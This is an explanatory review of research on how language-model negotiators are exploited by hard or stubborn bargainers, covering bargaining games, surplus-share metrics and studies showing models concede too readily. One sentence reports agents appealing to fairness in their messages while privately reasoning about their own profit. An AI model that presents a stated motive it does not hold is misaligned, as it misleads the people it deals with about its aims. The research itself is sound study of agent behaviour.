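# How Hard and Manipulative Bargainers Exploit Accommodating Language Models

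## What does it mean to exploit a bargainer?

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from an agreement settle its terms. For example, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a car, or two founders divide the proceeds of a company they are selling. Each side prefers different terms. Economists have modelled the problem mathematically since John Nash's work of 1950.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to a shopping assistant that already makes purchases and to emerging marketplaces in which AI agents act for both buyer and seller. The models often do the job badly. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, attribute this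 to the models' early training, which rewards fluency and agreeableness, whereas a negotiator has to stick to a numerical limit through many rounds of pressure.

An accommodating bargainer lowers its demand when the other side presses. A hard bargainer demands more than half and concedes little or nothing, and a manipulative one uses false displays or false claims to make the other side concede. Experiments can measure how much an accommodating model loses to such counterparts, but the result depends heavily on what the experimenter counts as a loss. The obvious measures, such as the price, the number of deals won and the number of deals closed, are all misleading.

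### The games

Most of the experiments use one of four games. In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a fixed sum, say 100. If the demands fit within the sum, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, describes a small version with a low, a middle and a high demand. In it, every pair of demands that exactly uses up the sum is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own demand. Fifty-fifty and seventy-thirty splits are both equilibria, and the rules don't determine which one the players reach, so the outcome depends heavily on what each player expects the other to demand.

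In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Affonso puts the average human offer at 40% of the sum, a figure from 37 cross-cultural studies. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. But people do reject low offers, which O'Connor describes as a kind of costly punishment, in which the responder gives up money to take money away from the proposer. A proposer who expects this has a selfish reason to offer more.

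With alternating offers, the players take turns to propose, and delay costs them something. The standard model is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982, and Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, built a large benchmark on it. Each player has a discount factor $\delta$, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it arrives one round later. The player who opens, A, has to offer B just enough that B would not rather wait a round and make the next proposal. Write $x$ for the share A keeps when A proposes and $y$ for the share B keeps when B proposes. Then $1-x=\delta_B\,y$ and $1-y=\delta_A\,x$, which gives

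$$x=\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}.$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, the opener keeps about 53%. If A's is 0.95 and B's is 0.8, A keeps 83%. B is less patient, so two flawless players would agree to this lopsided split in the first round, without any trickery. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in an early model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly shifted prices as if its discount factor had dropped.

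The fourth game is the closest to ordinary commerce. A buyer and a seller negotiate over one item, and each has a private reservation price, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will take. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, the seller posts a price and the two then alternate for up to ten rounds. The models send binding offers through a separate channel from the chat, so it is clear which prices are real offers. Each pair of models negotiated over the same 600 products. For 200 of them, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price could suit both and the right choice was to walk away.

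### Share instead of price

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. Negotiation manuals call this the BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A party that accepts less than its outside option loses by making the deal. Experimenters usually set the outside option to zero. The surplus is how much more the two sides get in total with a deal than without one, and a negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse.

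Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, and neither has anyone else to trade with. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off, and their combined gain, the surplus, is 20. At a price of 50, which Deng and colleagues call the fair price because it is the midpoint, each side gains 10. At 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer 5. A 10% increase in price therefore raises the seller's share of the surplus from 50% to 75% and halves the buyer's gain.

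In general, with a price $p$, a seller's limit $s$ and a buyer's limit $b$, the seller's surplus share is $(p-s)/(b-s)$ and the buyer has the rest. If the buyer valued the item at 140, the same five units would move the split by only five percentage points. A list of closing prices therefore tells us very little about who did well unless it includes the limits. The limits depend on outside options. If another shop offers our buyer the same item at 52, the buyer should refuse anything above 52, the surplus shrinks to 12, and the buyer would lose by paying 55. Inventing a rival offer changes how much surplus the other side believes there is to divide.

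A win rate measures how often a side takes more than half, but not by how much. A bargainer that gets 52 of 100 in nine deals and 10 in the tenth wins 90% of its negotiations but averages only 47.8.

Deal rates are a worse measure, because a model that accepts everything gets a perfect score. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated counterpart whose limits and decision rules they had written. Among models that closed at least 97% of the feasible deals, the share of surplus taken ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro took the smallest share and had the highest deal rate of any model, 99.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took the largest share, with a deal rate of 99.3%. Where no profitable deal exists, any deal that closes is a mistake by at least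 one side. In the 200 such cases that Bergemann and colleagues included, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, playing the seller, accepted a price below its own limit 2.3% of the time.

### Counting the deals that fail

Surplus share is also an incomplete measure because it is defined only when there is a deal. A bargainer who takes 70 of 100 in each deal but fails to close 30% of the time averages $0.7\times 70=49$, less than the 50 it would get by splitting equally every time. Its counterpart averages 21, and the remaining 30 is lost. The hard bargainer has hurt the other side badly without benefiting itself. To beat the equal split, a demand of 60 has to succeed more than about 83% of the time, a demand of 70 more than 71%, and a demand of 90 more than 56%.

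Zhang and colleagues' main measure multiplies the deal rate by the average share of the surplus won in closed deals. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, took more per deal than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.721 of the surplus against 0.699) but closed fewer deals (95.1% against 99.3%), so it scored slightly lower overall (0.686 against 0.694). That gap is within the margin of error, so GLM-5.1's extra toughness appears to have brought no overall gain. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, did badly on both counts. It closed 52.2% of feasible deals, took 0.363 of the surplus in those, and scored 0.189 overall, about half the score of a crude rule that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer.

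Not all published figures treat impasse this way. Bergemann and colleagues compute surplus share only over deals that closed within both parties' limits. Shapira and colleagues give a failed negotiation the top fairness score because both sides gain the same amount, zero. They also report an efficiency score, which is zero when a profitable deal collapses, and the two scores should be read together.

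A rejected offer is not an impasse, though, and it does little harm while another round remains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had humans, language models and Bayesian agents (statistical programs built for the task) trade under identical conditions. The Bayesian agents' aggressive proposals were frequently rejected, but those agents still took the most surplus. The language models accepted most offers. Bergemann and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a tournament of five models from 2025 and earlier. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps, and it had the highest surplus share and deal rate. Such an opening offer is an anchor, which pulls the final terms towards itself. A cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest surplus share and deal rate as a buyer. So tough bargainers don't necessarily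 make fewer deals, at least when they open far from their limit and then move. These results don't settle whether the same holds for a bargainer that never moves.

### Exploitation as a shift

From here on, exploitation means a shift in surplus share towards the counterpart, compared with what the same model gets from an ordinary partner, such as a copy of itself or another model with neutral instructions. If the model gets 50% from ordinary partners and 32% from a counterpart who feigns desperation, the feigning has shifted 18 percentage points to the counterpart. A 32% share alone doesn't show exploitation, because the model may get 32% against everybody, including copies of itself.

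Under this definition, a model that gives away two thirds of the surplus to every counterpart counts as unexploited, even though that is a poor result for its owner. But the definition isolates the effect of the tactic, and the baseline can be reported next to it. Average payoffs with impasses counted as zero should also be reported, for the reasons above.

The comparison is useful only if the rest of the situation stays the same. For example, Deng and colleagues found that moving first helped the seller when both sides knew each other's limits, so a test that changed both the opponent and who moved first would mix the two effects. Zhang and colleagues come close to the ideal design. They vary their simulated counterparts from candid to adversarial, while keeping the rules for drawing price limits the same and balancing who opens.

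Testing a model only against itself is also not enough. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), several large models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The large models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other, but they defected when paired with a small model that defected. The first set of results alone would have made them look like unconditional cooperators.

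### Best response and regret

The large models' switch is a best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. In the Nash demand game over 100, the best response to a player who will certainly demand 70 is to demand 30, since demanding more yields nothing.

When partners differ, the better strategy depends on how many of them demand an equal split. Suppose half demand 50 and the other half demand 70. Asking for 50 succeeds half the time and earns 25 on average, while asking for 30 always succeeds and earns 30, so yielding is better. If 80% of partners demand 50, asking for 50 earns 40 on average, so holding out is better. The two strategies earn the same when 60% of partners demand 50. Fairness plays no part in this calculation, and the same model could be right to yield in one market and hold out in another.

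Regret extends the idea to a whole population. An equilibrium mix is a blend of strategies against which nobody can earn more by switching. A strategy's regret is how much less it earns against that mix than the equilibrium strategies do. If bargainers at equilibrium average 45 and a model averages 38 against the same mix, its regret is 7. A regret of zero means the model could not have done better against that mix. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) treats each language model as a single strategy in a larger game, where the only decision is which model to send to bargain. It estimates the equilibria of that game and reports regret alongside total welfare and envy-freeness (whether neither side would rather have had what the other got).

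A model can have low regret and still be exploited. If it accepts 30 from an immovable opponent, it has made its best response, but it gets 20 points less than an ordinary partner would have left it.

### Four ways to reach the same bad deal

A poor result is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The same 70–30 split could have at least four causes, and each needs a different remedy.

The model may have a disposition to be fair or generous. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare models with human subjects and finds the models mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play. This is limited support for such a disposition, because the survey could rarely recover how large the differences were, and because "fairer" and "closer to equilibrium" are opposites in the ultimatum game, where equilibrium play means offering almost nothing.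 Cooperativeness is also a poor guide to bargaining. Affonso tested 25 models, and those that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained.

The concession may instead be rational, as the best response to an opponent who has credibly committed to a demand. Large models looked tough in the prisoner's dilemma because they sensibly responded to defectors by defecting. The same kind of adjustment makes a model look soft in the demand game, where the best reply to a greedy demand is to take what's left.

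A third possibility is error. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated a sale in which the seller's floor was \$225,000. Humans settled at \$230,000, the midpoint of the possible range. Two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, drifted to \$225,000 whether they were buying or selling. A fair bargainer would have settled near the middle, and a selfish seller would have pushed the price up, so the models seem to have fixed on a number. Some sellers also disclosed their reservation price early, against their instructions. Deng and colleagues found a related confusion in 2024, when their agents sometimes mistook the minimum acceptable price for a target. Instructions that explained the difference fixed this in all but very rare cases, which is good evidence that generosity wasn't the cause.

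Last, the model may just be weaker than its opponent. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and more than 30 models, stronger agents extracted more from weaker ones as the capability gap widened, though giving a model more room to reason did not reliably help it. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but it covers only four models, so the larger study deserves more weight on the general trend. The trend has exceptions, however. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model, took 0.640 of the surplus, ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 at 0.606 and GPT-5.4 at 0.531.

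Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate some of these causes experimentally. They ran each model on the same negotiations three times and compared the results with a calculated optimum. The model played once as normal, once with the correct probabilities about the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and stance, and once with those facts revealed. If the probabilities help, the model had been drawing poor inferences. If only full disclosure helps, it had been struggling with uncertainty. Any remaining gap is a failure to act on what the model knew, which they call control. For GPT-4o-mini, control made up 98% of the gap. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities closed only 1% of its gap, but full disclosure pushed it past the calculated optimum.

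The control category still includes both models that cannot use what they know to get a good price and models that could but don't try to. Changing the instructions is one way to tell them apart. If a model demands and gets more when plainly told to maximise its own gain, it already had the ability.

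## How accommodating are language models before anyone presses them?

To measure how far a tactic shifts the surplus, we need to know how models divide it without the tactic. By default, most models ask for less than they could get and accept most offers. But several are firm in one role and soft in the other, and some sellers give the entire surplus to a buyer running on the same model.

### Unclaimed tokens

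The broadest data come from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Most of the games, including a Nash demand game over 100 tokens, ran for ten rounds against the same partner, with the full history visible. In the Nash demand game, Anthropic's Claude models demanded 32% to 41% of the tokens, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When the cheaper models played each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

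Two players who each demand 35 get what they asked for and leave 30 of the 100 tokens unclaimed. Either could have demanded 65 and received it, given the other's demand of 35. In the Claude range, the unclaimed amount falls from 36 tokens when both players demand 32 to 18 when both demand 41.

In the ultimatum game, whatever the proposer gives up goes to the other player, but in the demand game, a player who asks for 35 gives the other side nothing, because each side gets only its own demand and the remainder goes to nobody. A low demand does protect against a clash. If no partner ever asks for more than 65, a demand of 35 always succeeds. A demand of 50 succeeds only against partners who ask for 50 or less, so it earns more on average when they make up over 70% of the population. With average demands between 32% and 51%, they probably did, although an average can hide a partner who alternates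 between modest and greedy demands. On these figures, most of the models would have earned more by asking for half.

A counterpart who learns that a model asks for 35 tokens can raise its own take from 35 to 65 without reducing the model's payoff, because the extra 30 tokens had been going unclaimed. An experimenter who recorded only the model's earnings would see no change, even though the counterpart's had nearly doubled.

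Affonso has limited evidence that cooperative models didn't demand less when they bargained, though the finding may be right. Only the 16 cheaper models played each other, and the most cooperative of those, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 57% of the time. The frontier Claude models, which cooperated about 70% of the time (mostly with partners that cooperated back), faced only fixed programs. They played each program once per game, so the data on their demands come from only a few matches. The range of 32% to 51% may also combine results from the demand game and two other negotiation games, because Affonso uses the same measure for all three.

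Sorted by company, the results even lean slightly the other way. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated most, and its models made low demands. OpenAI's newest models demanded more, and two of them, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, cooperated least of all 25. Two companies are too few to establish a correlation, but the results leave the question open.

### Offers that other models accept

Models are similarly cautious when they have to propose trades. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Someone who values blue at 20 cents and someone who values it at 90 can therefore both gain by swapping blue chips for green. Over nine turns, players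 alternated in offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two each accepted or refused. The researchers paid 216 people to play 144 of these games, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of Bayesian agents.

People tended to offer about one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have gained them almost nothing or left them worse off. Other models in the group usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave. Despite some refusals, their groups captured 74–80% of the largest possible gain from trade, compared with 54–69% for groups of people and groups of GPT-4o, and 42–45% for groups of Gemini.

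These percentages are totals for the whole group. If one copy of GPT-4o concedes 40 cents to another, the total doesn't change. GPT-4o's parity with people therefore shows that its groups found about as many worthwhile trades, but it is little evidence of how well a single GPT-4o protects its own interests. The Bayesian agents also benefited from playing each other, because the researchers had programmed them to accept any trade with a positive gain. They might have gained less against people, who turn down unfair offers. No group mixed the different kinds of player, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a Bayesian agent would take from GPT-4o, although a partner who offers five chips for one seems easy to exploit.

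Caution hurt the models even when no one in the group was trying to exploit them, because they often committed their chips early and then lacked the chips to accept a better trade later. Having a model draft several proposals and pick the best one didn't help much. Both models date from May 2024, so this result applies to an older generation. The researchers also tried two newer small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

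### Sellers that give up the whole surplus

The house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* shows a more extreme default. People split the \$10,000 of surplus evenly. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the median price was the seller's floor, which left the seller with none of the surplus. The seller's share was 13% with o4-mini and 35% with GPT-4.1-nano.

The researchers also looked at how the two sides got there. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

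$$y=d+b\tanh(ax-c),$$

where $y$ is the offer made in turn $x$. The parameter $d$ is the level around which the offers move, $2b$ is the most ground the negotiator covers, $a$ is the speed of the concession and $c$ helps to set its timing. Most of the movement happens between the two points where the curve bends most sharply, which lie about $1.32/|a|$ turns apart. In a negotiation of $T$ turns, the researchers' rigidity index is the fraction of time outside that window:

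$$\mathrm{CRI}=1-\frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}.$$

With six turns and $a=1$, the index is 0.78, and the negotiator holds its position most of the time and concedes in a short burst. With $a=0.25$, the index is 0.12, and the negotiator concedes a little in almost every turn.

In free conversation, human buyers scored 0.64. Every model scored lower as a buyer, from 0.39 for GPT-4.1-nano down to 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini. Model sellers scored closer to humans, at 0.56 to 0.74 against 0.72 for people. GPT-4o-mini was the most rigid model seller, yet it sold at its floor price. This is possible because the index measures when a negotiator concedes but not how much, so a seller can hold out for several turns and then concede everything at once.

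The buyers' success may be partly due to their instructions. In a second set of negotiations, the prompt gave the buyer a target price of \$225,000, which was also the seller's minimum. If the main experiment's prompt did the same, a buyer that opened at \$225,000 was following its instructions, and only the sellers' willingness to drop to that price needs explaining.

That second set varied the bargaining power of the two sides. In some scenarios, for instance, the seller had plenty of interested buyers and was in no hurry, and in others the buyer had a growing family and no other house in view. When the prompts also described the house and the prices of neighbouring houses, GPT-4o-mini closed at a median of \$225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano closed at the buyer's limit of \$235,000 in most of them, including the one in which only the buyer had a strong position. So two small models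 from the same company settled at opposite ends of the range, and bargaining power had little effect on either model's price.

### Firm as a buyer, soft as a seller

Stronger models respond to leverage, but less than they should. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer was a shop that resold stock at 60 a unit, and each unit cost the seller 30 to make. The buyer knew whether demand would be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They bargained over the quantity and the total payment for up to ten rounds, and each side knew both discount factors.

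When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the surplus depended heavily on which company had made the model:

| Company | Flagship | Mid-tier | Older or smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 54% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% |

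When Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer took 91% of the surplus, which could reflect aggressive buying or weak selling. Matches between the three flagships show evidence of both, but more of weak selling. Qwen3-Max took 61% of the surplus as a buyer from Gemini-3-Pro, but as a seller it kept 34% against GPT-5.2 and only 21% against Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro looked even-handed against itself but averaged 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller against the other two. Its opening offers claimed 82–92% of the surplus, and a copy of itself pushed back in a way that the other companies' models didn't.

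Liang and Xu also calculated how rational players would have divided the surplus. With a patient seller (a discount factor of 0.9) and an impatient buyer (0.4), the buyer should have got about 13% but got 40%. With the patience reversed, the buyer should have got about 91% but got 71%. The stronger, more patient side therefore got about 20 to 27 percentage points less than it would have under rational play. All nine models moved the split towards the middle in this way, which recalls GPT-4's older habit of splitting the difference between two offers.

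This is the best evidence in these studies that newer models are accommodating by default, because it compares their results with a calculated value for each position. It doesn't show that they insist on equal splits, since reversing which side was more patient moved the buyer's share 31 points in the right direction. Theory predicts a move of 78 points, so the models used roughly two fifths of their leverage.

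Agreeing to a loss is an extreme form of accommodation. Liang and Xu told every model to refuse unprofitable contracts, but 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest of the three tiers ended in one. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. The rate was 0.6% for the mid-tier models and zero for the flagships. In 109 of 138 such contracts, the buyer had promised to pay more than it could expect to earn from its customers. When flagships from different companies negotiated with each other, three of 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

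### Why the default might be soft

The most popular explanation for why models are accommodating is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Strategic Tradeoffs* offers three versions of it. Developers train models on cooperative conversations that reward avoiding friction. The models get no feedback on how the deal turns out, which might leave them passive and averse to risk. They may also have learned to avoid unequal outcomes. The researchers call the causes opaque and didn't test any of these explanations.

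Affonso suspects that Claude models' behavior comes from Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a method that trains a model against a written set of principles. Claude models resembled each other more closely than other companies' models did, and they wrote about fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often when explaining their choices. Affonso acknowledges that such observations can't establish a cause. Talk of fairness is also weak evidence that a model aims to be fair. In the negotiations Liang and Xu studied, some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit.

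Testing the training explanation requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this for 120 pairs of models, though for a different purpose. They took 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, and measured the probability that each model gave to each choice. The untrained ("base") versions predicted people better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. In bargaining over a sum of money, the base versions predicted better in 75 comparisons and the trained versions in 4. The result held when both versions read the same text, so the prompt format can't explain it. However, the trained versions predicted better in one-shot games and in the opening round of the longer ones.

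Shapira and colleagues suggest that the training teaches a model how people ought to behave, at the expense of how they do behave. People retaliate and hold grudges, and a model that predicts approved behaviour misses this once a game has some history. That fits the idea that assistants are too accommodating, and the paired design is a strength. But the study tested only prediction, and a model could misjudge how people respond and still ask for 70. What people ought to do is also ambiguous here, since the trained models' forecasts for one-shot games were closer to Nash equilibrium, and equilibrium play is often far from generous. A more direct test would be to have both versions of a model bargain under the same rules and compare what they ask for.

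Liang and Xu object that training on human feedback can't be a universal explanation, because a shared tendency to favour buyers would push every company's models in the same direction, whereas Alibaba's favoured buyers and OpenAI's favoured sellers. This is a good argument against a common bias towards one role, but a less convincing one against the training explanation in general. All nine models also drifted towards an even split, which training on human approval might well produce. The human writing that all three companies train on might well produce it too, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Nor can it show which part of a company's training makes its models favour buyers or sellers.

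The models may instead simply be cautious. Affonso's tests included the game of chicken, in which two players each choose whether to swerve or drive straight. Driving straight scores highest if the other player swerves, but both crash if neither does. Twenty of the 25 models had a risk-taking index, the fraction of rounds in which they took the risky option, below 0.09. Caution would also explain the low demands in the Nash demand game, where asking for more risks getting nothing. If failed demands carried no penalty, cautious models would ask for more, but models with a taste for fairness would not. Affonso didn't run that comparison, and attributes the caution to training that penalises extreme outputs, which is also a conjecture.

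Researchers have done more to test whether the models are just bad at the calculations. Poor calculation seems to explain many of the loss-making contracts, which were concentrated in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that don't reason at length before they reply. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does, agreed to a loss in only 2.9% of its negotiations, despite belonging to the same weak tier. However, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are also the oldest models in the study, so age could be responsible instead. Poor calculation doesn't explain how stronger models divide the surplus. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 with low, medium and high reasoning effort, and more effort led to quicker deals but didn't significantly change the split.

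Relative ability still matters within a family. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% from a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% from a GPT-5-mini seller. GPT-5.2 held out longer when selling, so part of the smaller model's apparent softness may come from failing to outlast its opponent.

The effect of the instructions is the best tested. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the discount factors written into the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain, but the design explained only 15% of the total variation. When the models could exchange only numerical offers, without chat, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%, while the split shifted towards the seller for Google's two stronger models. A model's default behaviour therefore depends on the prompt and on whether the model can chat.

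## What happens when the other side refuses to move?

The simplest way to press an accommodating bargainer is to make a demand and repeat it until the other side gives in. This requires no lies and little skill, and a few lines of code can do it. Game theorists have long known that this can work. In their models, though, the other side can tell a gain from a loss, which some language models have failed to do.

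### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) that a buyer can gain an advantage by making it very expensive for himself to give way. When many prices would suit both sides, either side could give way and still benefit, and both know it. Once the buyer has made giving way very expensive for himself, the seller has to choose between the buyer's price and no sale.

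Suppose again that an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits 20 if he pays more than 42. Paying 50 would now gain him 10 and cost him 20, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows this, the best she can do is sell at 42 and gain 2. By making some of his own options worse, the buyer gains 18 instead of the 10 he would gain at the midpoint.

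The bet works only if the seller knows about it, believes it, and hasn't already made a commitment of her own. If she has bound herself not to sell below 58, no deal is possible and the whole surplus of 20 is lost. Schelling also pointed out that a negotiator can send an agent whose instructions are hard to change. A bargaining program with a fixed price in its code is a good example, provided the other side knows the price is fixed.

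### Pretending to be stubborn

Few negotiators can arrange such a bet, but Abreu and Gul (2000) showed in *Bargaining and Reputation* that merely being suspected of stubbornness can have a similar effect. In their model, each side has a small probability of being an obstinate type, who makes one demand and never changes it. Everyone else is rational but can copy that demand. Both sides then hold out while delay shrinks the sum they are dividing. In lecture notes with the same title, Levin (2006) compares this to a war of attrition.

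Suppose A demands the share $\alpha_A$, B demands $\alpha_B$, and the demands add up to more than 1. By giving in, A gets what B's demand leaves, $1-\alpha_B$. If B gives in, A gets $\alpha_A$, which is $\alpha_A+\alpha_B-1$ more. Waiting costs A a fraction $r_A$ of its payoff per round, so A will wait only if B is likely enough to give in. In equilibrium, B gives in at exactly the rate that leaves A indifferent between waiting and giving in:

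$$\lambda_B=\frac{r_A\,(1-\alpha_B)}{\alpha_A+\alpha_B-1}.$$

Suppose both sides demand 70 of 100 and lose 10% per round to delay. Giving in yields 30 and winning yields 40 more, so each side gives in at a rate of about 7.5% per round. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be the obstinate type, which never gives in. If each side starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the other is obstinate, that chance reaches 100% after about 40 rounds, by which time every rational player has given in. A rational player expects only 30, the same as from giving in immediately, because the losses from delay cancel out the possible gain from winning.

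Small differences in reputation change this result greatly. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is obstinate, but A thinks there is only a 1% chance that B is. B's reputation builds too slowly to keep up, so a rational B usually gives in at the very start. In equilibrium, this happens with a probability of 80%. If B doesn't give in, the chance that B is obstinate rises to 5%, the same as A's. A expects $0.8\times 70+0.2\times 30=62$, while B still expects 30. A difference of four percentage points in reputation therefore roughly doubles A's payoff.

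Roger Myerson had already studied the case in which only one side might be committed. According to a later paper on *reputational bargaining*, he found that when both players are patient, that side gets close to its full demand, even if one player is more patient than the other. Abreu and Gul show that when obstinate types are very rare on both sides and could be making many different demands, delay disappears and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their impatience. Someone who loses 1% per round gets 75% against someone who loses 3%, the same split as in Rubinstein's model when offers come in quick succession.

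People behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory and added obstinate players. Their subjects copied the obstinate players' demands. They also found that some people conceded to the obstinate players in their opening demands.

Under this theory, then, conceding to a stubborn opponent can be reasonable, but B shouldn't accept less than it could get elsewhere. If A insists on 70 and B can get 35 elsewhere, B should leave, and A loses the deal by holding out.

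### Hard bargaining between people

Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, combined 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hard bargainers got better economic results, and soft bargainers got better results on social and emotional measures. Hard bargaining was most profitable when the negotiators could see each other, when the opponent was male, when negotiators were told to maximise their own result, and when they knew the range of possible deals. Soft bargaining was most profitable for negotiators who accurately matched the other side's concessions. The researchers also expected soft bargaining to beat hard bargaining when an impasse was likely and costly, but it didn't.

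*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants. An ambitious first offer improved the opener's final deal by 1.14 standard deviations compared with a moderate one. If results follow a bell curve, the typical ambitious opener did better than about 87% of moderate openers.

Ambitious openers also reached fewer deals, by 0.42 standard deviations. This finding rests on only 13 measurements, compared with 187 for the value of the deal, partly because earlier researchers often excluded failed negotiations. The pooled advantage therefore applies only to people who reached a deal, and an ambitious opener's average result must be less impressive once impasses are counted.

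Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments with 2,121 people to find out why ambitious offers influence counteroffers and lead to impasses. An ambitious offer made people think of facts that justified it, which pulled their counteroffers towards it. It also made people angry, which led to the impasses. Both effects were smaller in negotiations over several issues.

A firm tone helps too. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers posing as iPhone buyers on Craigslist won larger discounts with tough, firm messages than with warm ones. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, warm, friendly buyers paid 15% more on average.

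Anger thus helps keep hard bargaining between people in check. It leads them to refuse offers they would gain by accepting, so a greedy negotiator risks losing the deal. A language model that doesn't refuse such offers removes this risk. Models in the chip-trading experiment accepted most offers from other models, though none of those offers came from an opponent that had decided never to move.

### One item, take it or leave it

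Smithline and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested models against an opponent that refuses to move. In their game, two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. Each player has a private value for each item and a private outside option, so a player who hears "I can't accept that" can't check whether it's true.

The competitors were nine variants of language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and some simple rules. The researchers also wrote prompts with increasing amounts of strategic guidance and entered differently prompted versions of the same model as separate strategies. A player following one of the simple rules, called "tough", offers the other player only the single item that it values least itself, and never changes the offer.

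Suppose a model values that item at 10. If its outside option is 5, it should accept, because 10 is better than 5 and tough will never offer more. If its outside option is 45, accepting leaves it 35 worse off. Since the values are private, the item tough cares about least might be worth a lot to the other player, so an offer that looks stingy can be a good one. Accepting is clearly a mistake when the offer is worth less than the outside option.

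Two prompted versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made this mistake in about half of their turns against the tough bargainer. A version with reasoning switched on, which works through a problem at length before answering, made it in about a quarter.

These rates are per turn, and a stubborn opponent gets a new chance each time it repeats its offer. If the chance of accepting stayed at one half, a model that heard the same bad offer three times would accept it in 88% of games. At one quarter, it would accept in 58%. A real model's chance probably isn't constant, since refusing once may make it more likely to refuse again. But the tough opponent loses nothing by repeating its offer, and the model has to refuse every time to avoid the bad deal.

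### Error or generosity

A preference for fairness doesn't explain well why models accept one item while the other side keeps all the rest, because that is about as unequal as offers get. Someone who cared about equality would be among the first to refuse it, as people often do in the ultimatum game. Best response doesn't explain it either, since refusing gave a higher payoff.

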